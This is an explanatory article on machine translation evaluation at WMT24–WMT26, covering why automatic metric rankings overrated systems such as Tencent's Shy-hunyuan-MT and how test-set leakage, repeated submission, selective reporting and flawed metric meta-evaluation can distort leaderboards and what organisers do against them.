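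The human results were less one-sided. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of the 11 language pairs, Tower won in eight and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, won in nine. A win means a place in the top cluster, a group of entries that the statistical tests do not separate, so the two systems must have shared the top cluster in at least six pairs. The automatic ranking had put Tower ahead of Claude in every pair. In the human ranking, Tower was still the best system that any participating team submitted.

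Unbabel had chosen Tower's output by MBR decoding with COMET. Kocmi and colleagues think this is the likely cause of the disagreement, because they had used "the same metric" for the automatic ranking. AutoRank actually contained the related CometKiwi, not COMET itself. This probably made little difference, because MBR decoding with COMET also raised CometKiwi and MetricX scores in experiments by Pombal and colleagues. They also found that Tower's COMET lead was inflated, which supports the organisers' explanation.

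Unbabel also developed COMET and CometKiwi, so half of AutoRank came from a metric made by the company that ranked first. This is less serious than it looks because Unbabel had published both metrics, and WMT's rules explicitly allowed even teams in the most restricted track to use COMET. The organisers had also tried to limit bias by combining two metrics with different designs and underlying models.

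The inflated lead did little damage, because Tower would have qualified for human evaluation anyway. Inflation further down the list could have done more, because the organisers excluded from human evaluation any closed system outside the top third of the automatic ranking. A competitor's inflated score could have pushed a closed system below that cutoff, and no later result would have revealed the mistake.

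### WMT25: a small model ahead of the largest ones

The disagreement was larger a year later. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that human judges also evaluated. The judges placed it first, or tied for first, in only two. The ranges below come from the official results, which count the human translation as an entry. Most pairs had 19 entries.

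| Human rank | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| Tied for first (1–3 or 1–4) | English into Korean, English into Italian |
| 2, 2–3 or 2–4 | English into Czech, Russian, Chinese and Serbian; Czech into Ukrainian |
| 3–7 | Japanese into Chinese |
| 4–5 or 4–7 | English into Ukrainian, Czech into German |
| 5 or 5–6 | English into Icelandic, English into Estonian |
| 6 | English into Maasai |
| 8–12 | English into Japanese |
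| 11–16 | English into Egyptian Arabic |
| 19 | English into Bhojpuri |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. It came first among the machine systems in 14 language pairs, although a human translation beat it in four of those. Kocmi and colleagues call Shy-hunyuan-MT's performance "considerably lower" than that of the top systems. This is true for Icelandic, where it scored 63.2 out of 100 to Gemini's 77.6, but overstates the gap elsewhere. It scored 87.1 to Gemini's 88.7 for English into Czech, and 78.7 to 79.4 for English into Italian.

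Shy-hunyuan-MT's results were excellent for a model of its size. It was the best constrained system and won that category in ten language pairs. It outscored the human translation in seven of the 15 pairs that had one, including English into Russian (80.2 to 70.5). Without the automatic ranking, most people would have called the entry a success.

### How Tencent built the entry

Zheng and colleagues describe a process in which metrics had a role at several stages. The team first continued the general training of a Hunyuan model on parallel and single-language text. It then trained the model on past WMT data and on translations by larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, giving more weight to translations that scored well on automatic metrics. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

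$$r = 0.2\,\mathrm{BLEU} + 0.4\,\mathrm{XCOMET} + 0.4\,\mathrm{DeepSeek}$$

The last term is a score from DeepSeek-V3 acting as an LLM judge. For its entry, the team generated five candidate translations of each text, with different amounts of randomness. A second model, trained with the same reward, either picked the best candidate or wrote a new translation based on all five.

At WMT25, AutoRank combined five scores, three of which closely resembled parts of this reward. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the reward used the largest version of xCOMET, while AutoRank used a smaller one. The reward's DeepSeek judge used a GEMBA prompt, as did AutoRank's two judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. The other two scores came from MetricX and CometKiwi, learned metrics that often rise along with xCOMET.

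The organisers suggest in their discussion of the results that this reward caused the disagreement, but in their conclusion they instead attribute it to bias from MBR decoding. That explanation fits the entry less well, because neither their list of methods nor the team's paper mentions MBR decoding for this system, although having a trained model choose among candidates could have a similar effect.

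Readers can check the explanation against the individual scores. The table combines the automatic scores for English into Czech from the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* with the later human scores. Lower scores are better only for MetricX.

| System | xCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | 6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
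| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | 5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | 0.630 | 6.6 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Command A | 0.524 | 0.609 | 7.6 | 82.5 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | 6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first only because of the three learned metrics. Both LLM judges ranked it third, slightly behind Gemini and GPT-4.1. Its xCOMET score was 0.065 above Gemini's, a larger gap than the 0.050 between Gemini and Command A. But human evaluators scored Gemini 12.3 points above Command A and 1.6 points above Shy-hunyuan-MT. An xCOMET lead that large would normally indicate a much better system, so Shy-hunyuan-MT's xCOMET score was almost certainly inflated.

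The LLM judges also made mistakes, rating GPT-4.1 about level with Shy-hunyuan-MT, although its human score was six points lower. The human scores for this language pair came from a single annotator, so small differences between them mean little.

The same inflation was more extreme for Laniqo, which had used CometKiwi and xCOMET to choose its output. Its entry had the second-highest xCOMET score, but human judges ranked it near the bottom. For Japanese into Chinese, CometKiwi had scored Laniqo's model higher than GPT-4.1, but the judges ranked Laniqo last of the 19 entries.

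### English into Japanese, worked through

English into Japanese is a good pair for measuring the disagreement, because Shy-hunyuan-MT fell a long way there between the automatic and human rankings, and the translations were in the right language. The official results cover 18 machine systems and a human translation, which came first. The table leaves out the human translation and numbers the systems from 1 to 18 in each ranking, using the published order where rounded scores are equal. The last column is the squared difference between each system's two ranks, $d^2$.

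| System | Human score | Human place | AutoRank place | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Algharb | 85.7 | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| Mistral Medium | 84.8 | 3 | 10 | 49 |
| Wenyiil | 84.4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| CommandA-WMT | 82.2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 79.9 | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.3 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude 4 | 79.3 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
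| UvA-MT | 79.3 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| ONLINE-B | 78.0 | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| In2x | 77.8 | 12 | 2 | 100 |
| GemTrans | 76.2 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| KIKIS | 76.2 | 14 | 6 | 64 |
| Systran | 75.6 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| NTTSU | 73.3 | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Yolu | 72.6 | 17 | 13 | 16 |
| Laniqo | 67.8 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two rankings of $n$ systems. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The squared differences add up to 350, so

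$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 350}{18\times 323} \approx 0.64$$

The overall correlation shows moderately good agreement, even though the ranking puts the wrong system first. Removing Shy-hunyuan-MT and renumbering the rest changes the correlation only slightly, to 0.65. An organiser who reports only this figure can therefore miss a serious error at the top of the ranking.

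Most of the agreement comes from the weaker systems. Among the nine with the best AutoRank, the correlation is 0.03, so their automatic order was almost unrelated to their human order. Correlations usually shrink when systems are closer in quality, and nine is a small sample, but readers of a ranking mostly care about the top systems.

Reranking alone does not explain which systems rose or fell in the human ranking. In2x, Algharb and Wenyiil all used MBR decoding, but In2x placed ten places lower with human judges than under AutoRank, while the other two placed higher. Mistral Medium, which rose seven places, was a general-purpose model that the organisers themselves had prompted.

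Scores also varied by type of text. In2x scored between 81.9 and 83.6 on news, social media and speech, close to the leading systems, but only 60.8 on fiction. Shy-hunyuan-MT trailed Gemini by 84.3 to 86.0 on speech and by 75.6 to 87.3 on fiction. All the fiction came from two chapters of one amateur story. Some of the disagreement on this pair may therefore reflect how the systems handled that story, and a different story could have changed the human ranking.

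### Causes other than the reward

Shy-hunyuan-MT's two worst results have little to do with overfitting. In Egyptian Arabic, the four systems with the best AutoRank (Shy-hunyuan-MT, Wenyiil, Algharb and GemTrans) all received human scores below 4 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and their annotators had instructions to score text in the wrong language as zero. Even Gemini averaged 0.9 on news, but 80.8 or more on the other types of text. The metrics largely failed to detect the problem, and GPT-4.1, as a judge, gave Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations 75.0.

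The automatic and human rankings broadly agreed for Bhojpuri, where the entry did poorly in both. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 systems in AutoRank, which used only the chrF variant for this language, and human judges gave it 1.7 out of 100. Zheng and colleagues report a chrF score of 40.6 for their system in Bhojpuri, but the preliminary ranking gives it 28.8. The higher figure is identical to Gemini's score in that ranking, so it may be a copying error.

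The disagreement over Maasai is harder to explain by overfitting to learned metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the chrF variant but sixth with the judges. The team had not used chrF in its reward, though it had used BLEU, which also counts matching text. No entry scored above 10 out of 100 for Maasai, so neither ranking is much evidence of useful translation.

The remaining pattern suggests that the model's automatic scores were inflated by roughly the same amount in every language, while its quality varied. In languages that the model handled well, such as Czech and Russian, the extra points only moved it from second place to first. In Estonian and Icelandic, where it was weaker, they moved it up from about fifth. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*, which describes closely related models, does not list Estonian or Icelandic among the supported languages, but it also omits Serbian, in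 which the entry did well.

Training a system with metrics also does not always inflate its rank. Google trained GemTrans by reinforcement learning with rewards based on translation metrics, and deliberately submitted the version with the freer style. For English into Italian, GemTrans ranked fifth by AutoRank but tied for first in the human evaluation.

The published results support the conclusion that learned metrics overrated Tencent's final system, but they cannot show how much of the excess came from the reward, the second model or the metrics' existing biases. Separating the reward's effect from the other two would require human scores for the same model before reinforcement learning, and the published results include none.

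### No evidence of intent

None of the three cases shows that a team set out to gain rank without improving its translations. Zheng and colleagues published the formula for their reward and explained that they chose xCOMET because it agrees closely with human judgments. The WMT organisers included learned metrics in AutoRank for much the same reason. Teams and organisers who both look for the best available metrics will often pick the same ones, even if nobody is trying to exploit the ranking.

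A team that wanted to cheat would also have gained little in the official results, since the human evaluation replaced the automatic ranking wherever it took place. The benefit was publicity before the human results came out. The preliminary ranking appeared in August 2025 with a clear warning that the human results would supersede it. In September, while those results were still pending, Tencent announced in the abstract of the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* that its models ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs, without mentioning that the ranking was automatic. Tencent also cited Estonian and Icelandic there as examples of the models' strength, but human judges ranked several other systems higher in both languages. The announcement was misleading, but it is evidence only of how Tencent presented the result, not of why the team chose its reward.

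WMT25 evaluated 15 language pairs, including English into German, Hindi and Turkish, with automatic metrics alone. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all 15, which account for half of its 30 first places. These rankings remain the official results, even though they are based on the same kinds of metric that had overrated the system elsewhere.

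## Rules for test data and submissions

The disputed rankings at WMT24 and WMT25 resulted from problems with scoring. Before scoring begins, organisers can block several other ways of gaining an undeserved rank, mostly by controlling what teams see and which entries count. The table lists the usual steps, with examples from WMT's 2026 rules and the WMT25 findings by Kocmi and colleagues.

| Step | Example | What it prevents |
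|---|---|---|
| Collect new source texts | News from February 2025 for a test that summer | Translating from memory |
| Keep references secret | Teams receive only the source texts | Tuning on the answers |
| Select difficult texts | A program picks the hardest news, speech and social media | Near-ties that chance decides |
| Check completeness | A team may skip a language, but not a document within it | Leaving out texts the system translates badly |
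| Check format | Paragraph breaks must match the source | Scoring a translation against the wrong passage |
| Check the language | WMT25 looked into any system with over 10 per cent of its output apparently in the wrong language | Credit for fluent text in another language |
| Hide team names | The leaderboard is anonymous until submissions close | Early publicity |
| Count one entry per team | Each team names its primary entry before the human evaluation | Picking the winner afterwards |
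| Require disclosure | A questionnaire and a system paper | Results that nobody can explain |
| Run a constrained track | Under 20 billion parameters, with public weights | Winning through size alone |

The format check can reject a lot of output. At WMT26, 1,191 of the documents that Kanojia and colleagues translated contained HTML or JSON, and only 62.6 per cent of their candidate translations kept the right number of elements. Their metrics ignored the markup, so reranking alone could have selected a file that the organisers would reject. Language checks need human review. At WMT25 the language identifier classified much of the Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian, but classified the same text correctly after the organisers converted it to Cyrillic.

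### What a leaked test set is worth

New source texts are the main protection against leakage, or contamination. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a leak can inflate a score. They first searched public training data for test examples, found about 10 per cent of the examples already there, and removed these from the test sets. They then trained language models with one billion and eight billion parameters on the same public data, adding WMT23 test examples in various ways, and compared the results with a model trained without them.

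When the training data contained each source text together with its translation, BLEU rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Source texts alone, or translations alone, had small and inconsistent effects. Storing the two separately, as a website might, inflated scores less than keeping them together but more than including only the translations.

Test examples are also good training data, so some of the gain could have reflected real improvement in translation. To check, the researchers scored the same models on the WMT24 test set, which they had not leaked. The average gain was up to 26 BLEU points larger on WMT23 than on WMT24, so in the worst cases most of the WMT23 gain came from memorization.

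Timing also mattered. In one German-to-English run with 100 copies of each example, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 after some 100,000 more training steps. Examples spread evenly through training had the most lasting effect. Accidental leaks are probably spread this way, because developers usually shuffle their data. For Yoruba and Wolof, which the models had barely seen, even 100 copies made no real difference.

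MetricX showed broadly the same pattern as BLEU, so switching to a learned metric does not solve the problem. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain, because Kocyigit and colleagues used one ordering of the data and one starting point for each model, and many competing systems are much larger than those models.

These results make it far more important for organisers to protect the references than the source texts. The old Japanese stories at WMT25 were therefore only a modest risk, and sending source texts to teams and commercial services is also fairly safe. But once WMT publishes the references, the test set is no longer fresh. Anyone who suspects a leak can compare a system's lead on an old test set with its lead on a new one. A lead that appears only on the old set is suspicious, although a difference in subject matter could also cause it.

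### Choosing texts that separate the systems

New texts can still be too easy. If the best systems translate nearly everything well, the differences between them become so small that their ranking depends on chance. WMT25 therefore used difficulty sampling. A program called sentinel-src-25, trained to predict translation quality from the source text alone, scored each paragraph, and the organisers averaged the scores for each document. They kept the hardest documents and discarded any that were garbled.

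For the speech texts, they collected about 2,700 videos in each source language and took a random clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each video. They then discarded 90 per cent of the clips and removed about two-thirds of the rest by hand, which left between 59 and 86 per language.

Since the program doesn't use translations, it cannot favor a particular system's wording. But the hardest texts are not typical, and a system that scores highest on them may not be the best for everyday work. Some of the difficulty also had little to do with translation. Speech received the lowest human scores at WMT25, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to errors in the automatic transcripts.

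There were too few stories for difficulty sampling, and fiction received the highest scores. For English into Estonian, the top system averaged 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. The lack of sampling may explain part of this gap. Annotators who look for errors may also give high scores to fiction that is correct but dull.

### Why repeated scoring inflates results

Suppose a team has ten variants of a system, all equally good, and scores each one on the same test set. Each score has a standard error of 0.5 points, meaning that it typically misses the true value by about that much. Some variants get lucky, and the team reports the best. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected excess is

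$$0.5 \times 1.54 \approx 0.77 \text{ points}$$

where 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The excess grows with the number of attempts, though more and more slowly:

| Variants tried | How much better the best one appears than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.25 |

On a new test set, the chosen variant would on average lose the whole excess. In practice, variants of one system tend to succeed and fail on the same passages, which reduces the excess. If they share half of the error variance, the excess for ten variants falls from 0.77 to 0.54, which is still enough to change a close ranking. At WMT25, only 0.7 points separated Gemini 2.5 Pro from Shy-hunyuan-MT for English into Italian.

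A team that uses each score to plan its next attempt can do more damage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this on a simple task with hidden yes-or-no answers. An attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote on each question. Each remaining set is right on slightly more than half of the scored questions, and voting combines these small advantages. In the paper's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 answers. The final submission did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

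A translation team that could upload as often as it liked might change a few sentences at a time and keep whatever raised its BLEU score. It would gradually recover the wording of the secret reference translation without improving its system.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. They state it in terms of loss, an error measure between 0 and 1 where lower is better:

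1. The organiser chooses a margin $\eta$ and starts with no best score.
2. When a submission arrives, the program computes its loss on the hidden data.
3. If the loss beats the displayed best by more than $\eta$, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and displays it.
4. Otherwise, the program displays the old best again and keeps the new loss secret.

With a margin of 0.01 and a displayed best loss of 0.30, a submission with a loss of 0.295 leaves the display unchanged, while one with a loss of 0.284 changes it to 0.28. The loss cannot fall below 0, so a team can trigger only a limited number of updates, and it learns almost nothing from small lucky gains.

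The guarantee covers the best score so far, not every submission. Let $L_i$ be the true loss of submission $i$, meaning its average on unlimited new data, and $B_t$ the number on display after submission $t$. With a suitable margin, $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden examples, it holds with high probability that

$$\max_{t\le k}\left|\min_{i\le t} L_i - B_t\right| \le O\left(\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

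The $O$ notation leaves out constant factors. On a leaderboard that displays every score, the error can grow with $\sqrt{k/n}$, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 can multiply the error by ten. With 4,000 examples, the same increase in submissions raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13 per cent.

Since a good margin is hard to guess, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It requires an improvement of at least $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-example differences in loss between the new submission and the best one so far. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Only a few of the top ten places differed from Kaggle's ranking, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test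 shows that the Ladder does no harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack and the proof.

A team with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. This could affect open platforms such as the one WMT25 used, which did not verify teams before they submitted.

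The Ladder is a poor fit for a yearly translation task. WMT25 had about 330 passages for a typical language pair from English. With ten submissions and constant factors ignored, the bound on the Ladder's error is about 29 points out of 100, while the leading systems are often only a point or two apart. The proof also assumes independent examples, but the 85 English fiction passages came from two chapters of one story. Because WMT's test is open only briefly and human judges score the entries afterwards, counting only one entry per team removes most of the benefit of repeated attempts and is much simpler. The Ladder would better suit a permanent benchmark with thousands of unrelated passages. Even there, it would only keep the displayed score close to what the metric would give on new text, and would not correct a metric that overrates a system.

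### Selective submission

Counting one entry per team works only if the team has to choose it before the results are known. Some companies could choose afterwards on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for general-purpose language models where visitors type a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these comparisons and 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

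If all 27 of Meta's variants had been equally good and the errors in their scores independent, the highest-scoring one would have appeared about two standard errors better than it was. The variants probably did differ in quality, so part of any advantage from choosing among them would have been real. All these scores came from human votes, so human evaluation alone does not prevent selective submission.

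Private testing also gave companies more of the site's prompts, which they could use for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test drawn from similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and tested private variants of its own for the study. The researchers recommend publishing every score, with no option to retract it, and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

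WMT's rule is stricter on the point that matters most, because each team has to choose its primary entry before it knows the human scores. At WMT26, Kanojia and colleagues entered seven systems and received human scores for one. However, the rule applies to teams, not organisations. The WMT25 list includes five systems with Charles University's abbreviation in their names. They used different approaches, and the university entered them openly. Still, an organisation with five entries has more chances of a lucky result than an organisation with one, so readers should look at all five.

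### Disclosure and the constrained track

In 2026, WMT accepted a system only if its team had filled in a questionnaire about the model. The questionnaire replaced the short abstract of earlier years. Teams also had to write a paper that named their tools and training data and explained how their method differed from the usual one. System papers must carry their authors' names, and WMT rejects without review any paper it cannot link to a submission (WMT, 2026).

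These papers make metric overfitting much easier to diagnose, though they do not prevent it. Outsiders could connect Shy-hunyuan-MT's training with the metrics in AutoRank because Tencent published its reward formula. Organisers who use a questionnaire should ask about every metric and judge the team used, including those for filtering data, comparing saved versions of the model and choosing the final output. It is also worth asking how many variants the team tried. Teams can leave things out, and nobody outside the team can check the answers for a closed system.

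The constrained track allows a stronger check because teams must release their weights, so other researchers can run the model and test whether its translations are as good as those in the competition. For 2026, WMT tightened the size limit of 20 billion parameters. It now counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each word, and adds together the sizes of any models a team combines.

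The limit makes comparisons fairer, but it applies only to the final system. Teams may still use far larger models to create training data, and the rules do not cap the number of candidate translations. A small model that generates 128 candidates for each passage can therefore compete with one that translates each passage once.

### Test suites

A test suite is a collection of source texts that focuses on one kind of problem, such as idioms or legal terms, and has its own method of evaluation. In its call for test suites, WMT (2026) warns that serious flaws can be "hidden in the average". Suppose a system mistranslates half of all idioms, 4 per cent of the passages contain one, and each failure lowers a passage's score by 40 points. The system's average falls by only 0.8 points, which could easily go unnoticed. In a suite of 200 idioms, it would mistranslate about 100.

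Outside researchers build the test suites and send them to the organisers, who add them to the main test data. Teams have to translate everything, and the organisers return the translations to the researchers for analysis. At WMT25 the suites contributed 72,449 passages across all language pairs. Six of the suites showed that leading systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, complex sentences, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

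The WMT26 programme that Machine Translate published includes a test suite by Lisa Vasileva on texts that language models refuse to translate. Refusals may be rare enough to barely affect an average score, but they make a system useless for some customers. Another test suite, by Yusuf Öztop, checks whether systems translating from Turkish default to masculine forms for people in certain occupations. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the system often has to choose between them.

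A team would find it hard to tune for the test suites, because it does not know in advance what they will contain or how their authors will score the results. It also has little reason to try. In *Re: Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites*, Kocmi (2026) told a participant that the suites are not part of the human evaluation that decides the ranking, but that the organisers wanted to make them more visible that year. WMT publishes the source sentences afterwards, so an author who wants to repeat the test needs new ones.

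### Optimising without seeing the test

None of these rules stops a team from optimising for a public metric. A metric's flaws are much the same from one year's texts to the next, so a team can learn to exploit them on old data, without the new test references. For WMT26, Wu and colleagues stayed within the rules when they compared ways of selecting translations on the WMT25 benchmark and then used pairwise judging on the new source texts.

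Shy-hunyuan-MT also met the main requirements at WMT25, but the automatic ranking overrated it. Tencent had translated unseen texts, named one primary entry, published a paper and released the weights.

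## How metrics are chosen, and how that contest can be gamed

Submission rules cannot help when a metric scores a worse system higher than a better one, so organisers need to know which metrics to trust. Most of the evidence comes from WMT's shared task for metrics, which has its own leaderboard. Developers submit metrics, which are programs that score the translations from the General Machine Translation task, and the organisers rank them by how closely their scores agree with human ones, a process called meta-evaluation. A metric can rise in this ranking without getting better at judging translations, because every measure of agreement has flaws.

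### Counting pairs of systems

Pairwise accuracy, which WMT used from 2021 to 2023, is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. Take four systems with invented scores:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0 | 0.86 |
| B | 84.8 | 0.87 |
| C | 78.0 | 0.84 |
| D | 70.0 | 0.80 |

The metric orders five of the six pairs correctly and gets only A and B wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would average 0.5. Getting A and B wrong lowers the accuracy as much as getting A and D wrong would, although people scored A and B only 0.2 points apart.

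Soft pairwise accuracy, which Pombal and colleagues used to test corrected COMET scores, gives a smaller penalty here. Suppose the p-values for A against B are 0.45 with human scores and 0.60 with the metric's scores, which gives an agreement of 0.85. If the p-values for each of the other five pairs differ by 0.01, the average agreement across the six pairs is 0.97. The penalty is small because neither the metric nor the annotators could separate A from B.

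Lavie and colleagues ran the WMT25 results through both measures, and the scores hardly changed. But soft pairwise accuracy sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for the older measure, so its main advantage is in distinguishing between metrics.

Neither measure gives special weight to the top of the ranking. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and only ten of them compare two of the best five. A metric could get all ten wrong and still have a pairwise accuracy of 0.95. In the WMT25 results for English into Japanese, AutoRank ordered 114 of the 153 pairs of machine systems correctly, an accuracy of 0.75, but among the five systems that people rated highest it got only five pairs out of ten, the number expected by chance. Ten pairs are a small sample, but in Pombal and colleagues' test, COMET's agreement with people also dropped sharply when only the strongest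 rivals counted.

### Credit for ties

A metric that ranks systems well may still be bad at choosing between two translations of the same passage, so WMT measures this separately. Here ties matter. Under MQM, for example, all flawless translations get the same score. If $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $T$ the number tied in both sets of scores and $N$ the number of all pairs, accuracy is

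$$\frac{C+T}{N}$$

Suppose people give three translations 90, 90 and 60. A learned metric gives them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.70, and an LLM judge gives them 95, 95 and 80. The judge agrees with people on all three pairs, but the learned metric agrees on only two because it almost never gives two translations exactly the same score. If people had given 90, 88 and 60, the learned metric would have agreed on all three pairs and the judge on two. A metric's rank can therefore depend on how often human scores tie and whether the measure used to rank metrics counts those ties. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag pointed out this problem in 2023 and proposed tie calibration as a remedy.

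*TASER* (2025) explains that calibration gives a metric credit for predicting ties on its own natural scale. The program treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a margin, and it uses the margin that gives the metric its highest accuracy. With a margin of 0.02, the learned metric would get all three pairs right in the first case.

Calibration can add ties but cannot break them, so it doesn't help a judge that gives half of all translations a 95. It also uses the test data to pick the margin, which shows every metric at its best. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that such techniques are unreliable, so they limit their study to whole systems.

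For 2026, WMT switched to Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which avoids the problem. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced the measure. For each pair of translations of the same passage, PDP takes the difference in human score and the difference in metric score, then correlates the two sets of differences across all passages. If people give three translations 90, 88 and 20, the differences are 2, 70 and 68, so the order of the two good translations barely affects the result, and a tie between them does no harm.

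PDP's weakness follows from the same arithmetic. A metric can score well by recognising broken output, even if it is useless for choosing between good translations. Linear correlations have long had this problem, which is one reason WMT had moved to rankings.

### Metrics that see only part of the input

In 2024, Perrella and colleagues built three "sentinel" metrics to catch faults in the measures used to rank metrics. They trained all three on past human ratings, but gave one only the source text, another only the translation and the third only the reference. Because each lacks essential information, a sound measure should rank all three near the bottom.

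A metric that uses only the source text can still score well if metrics are evaluated by comparing translations of different texts. Hard texts get lower human scores, so the metric only has to predict which texts are hard. WMT now compares only translations of the same passage, as Perrella and colleagues recommended. The source-only sentinel metric gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it is right about a pair only when the human scores are also tied. Its passage-level accuracy at WMT25 was 0.193, which suggests that about a fifth of the pairs had tied human scores.

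The sentinel that scores only the translation is harder to beat. Its accuracy at WMT25 was 0.494, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 as a judge (0.489) and CometKiwi (0.484), both of which use the source. Lavie and colleagues are satisfied that the sentinels ranked low, but a metric that doesn't use the source should not beat two that do. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* compares four ways of measuring agreement on passages in WMT24 data, and this type of sentinel ranks from sixth to 16th depending on the measure. DiIanni and Deutsch report that PDP ranks the sentinels properly.

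### Accuracy against fluency

The translation-only sentinel can measure fluency, and it is rewarded as if it also measured accuracy because more fluent systems are usually more accurate. Shayegh and colleagues used the error types in MQM to split each system's score into an accuracy part and a fluency part. In five test sets from 2023 and 2024, the same system was better on both in 67 to 74 per cent of pairs of systems.

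In the remaining 26 to 33 per cent of pairs, the system with fewer accuracy errors had the better total human score 86 per cent of the time. This is partly because annotators treat accuracy errors as more serious, which Shayegh and colleagues do not correct for because they consider it a matter of expert judgment. The rest comes from the choice of systems. If the systems in a test differ widely in accuracy but are all about equally fluent, measuring fluency does little to improve a metric's results.

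To isolate the second cause, the researchers divided the variation between systems by the variation within each system. The ratio averaged 38.5 for accuracy and 7.7 for fluency. They then built artificial systems from the existing translations. For each passage, one artificial system received the most accurate translation, the next received the second most accurate, and so on. A second set did the same for fluency. With both sets together the ratios were 93.6 and 72.4, and the metrics changed places:

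| Metric | Pairwise accuracy, original systems | Pairwise accuracy, balanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi, largest version | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) |
| MetricX-24, without reference | 0.888 (2nd) | 0.820 (4th) |
| MetricX, retrained by the researchers | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) |
| COMET-22 | 0.850 (8th) | 0.800 (8th) |

The human ratings were the same in both columns. A developer who wants to win the metrics task therefore has good reason to build a metric that favours accuracy, and a translation team that optimises for the winning metric will lose little if its translations are stiff. Balancing the systems is not clearly right, though, because no real competition contains a system that always produces the most fluent of a dozen translations, and many users would rather have accuracy. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) makes the balance an adjustable setting, so the organiser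 at least has to choose it openly.

### Which metrics agreed best in 2025 and 2026

The WMT25 figures below average 14 language pairs with references. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Systems (soft pairwise accuracy) | Passages (accuracy with tie calibration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| GEMBA-v2 | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
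| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel, translation only | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel, source only | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

CometKiwi ranked systems barely better than a program given no translations. LLM judges did best at ranking systems but did badly on passages, where older metrics took the top three places. Ties may explain some of this, but Lavie and colleagues did not establish a cause. They note that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied.

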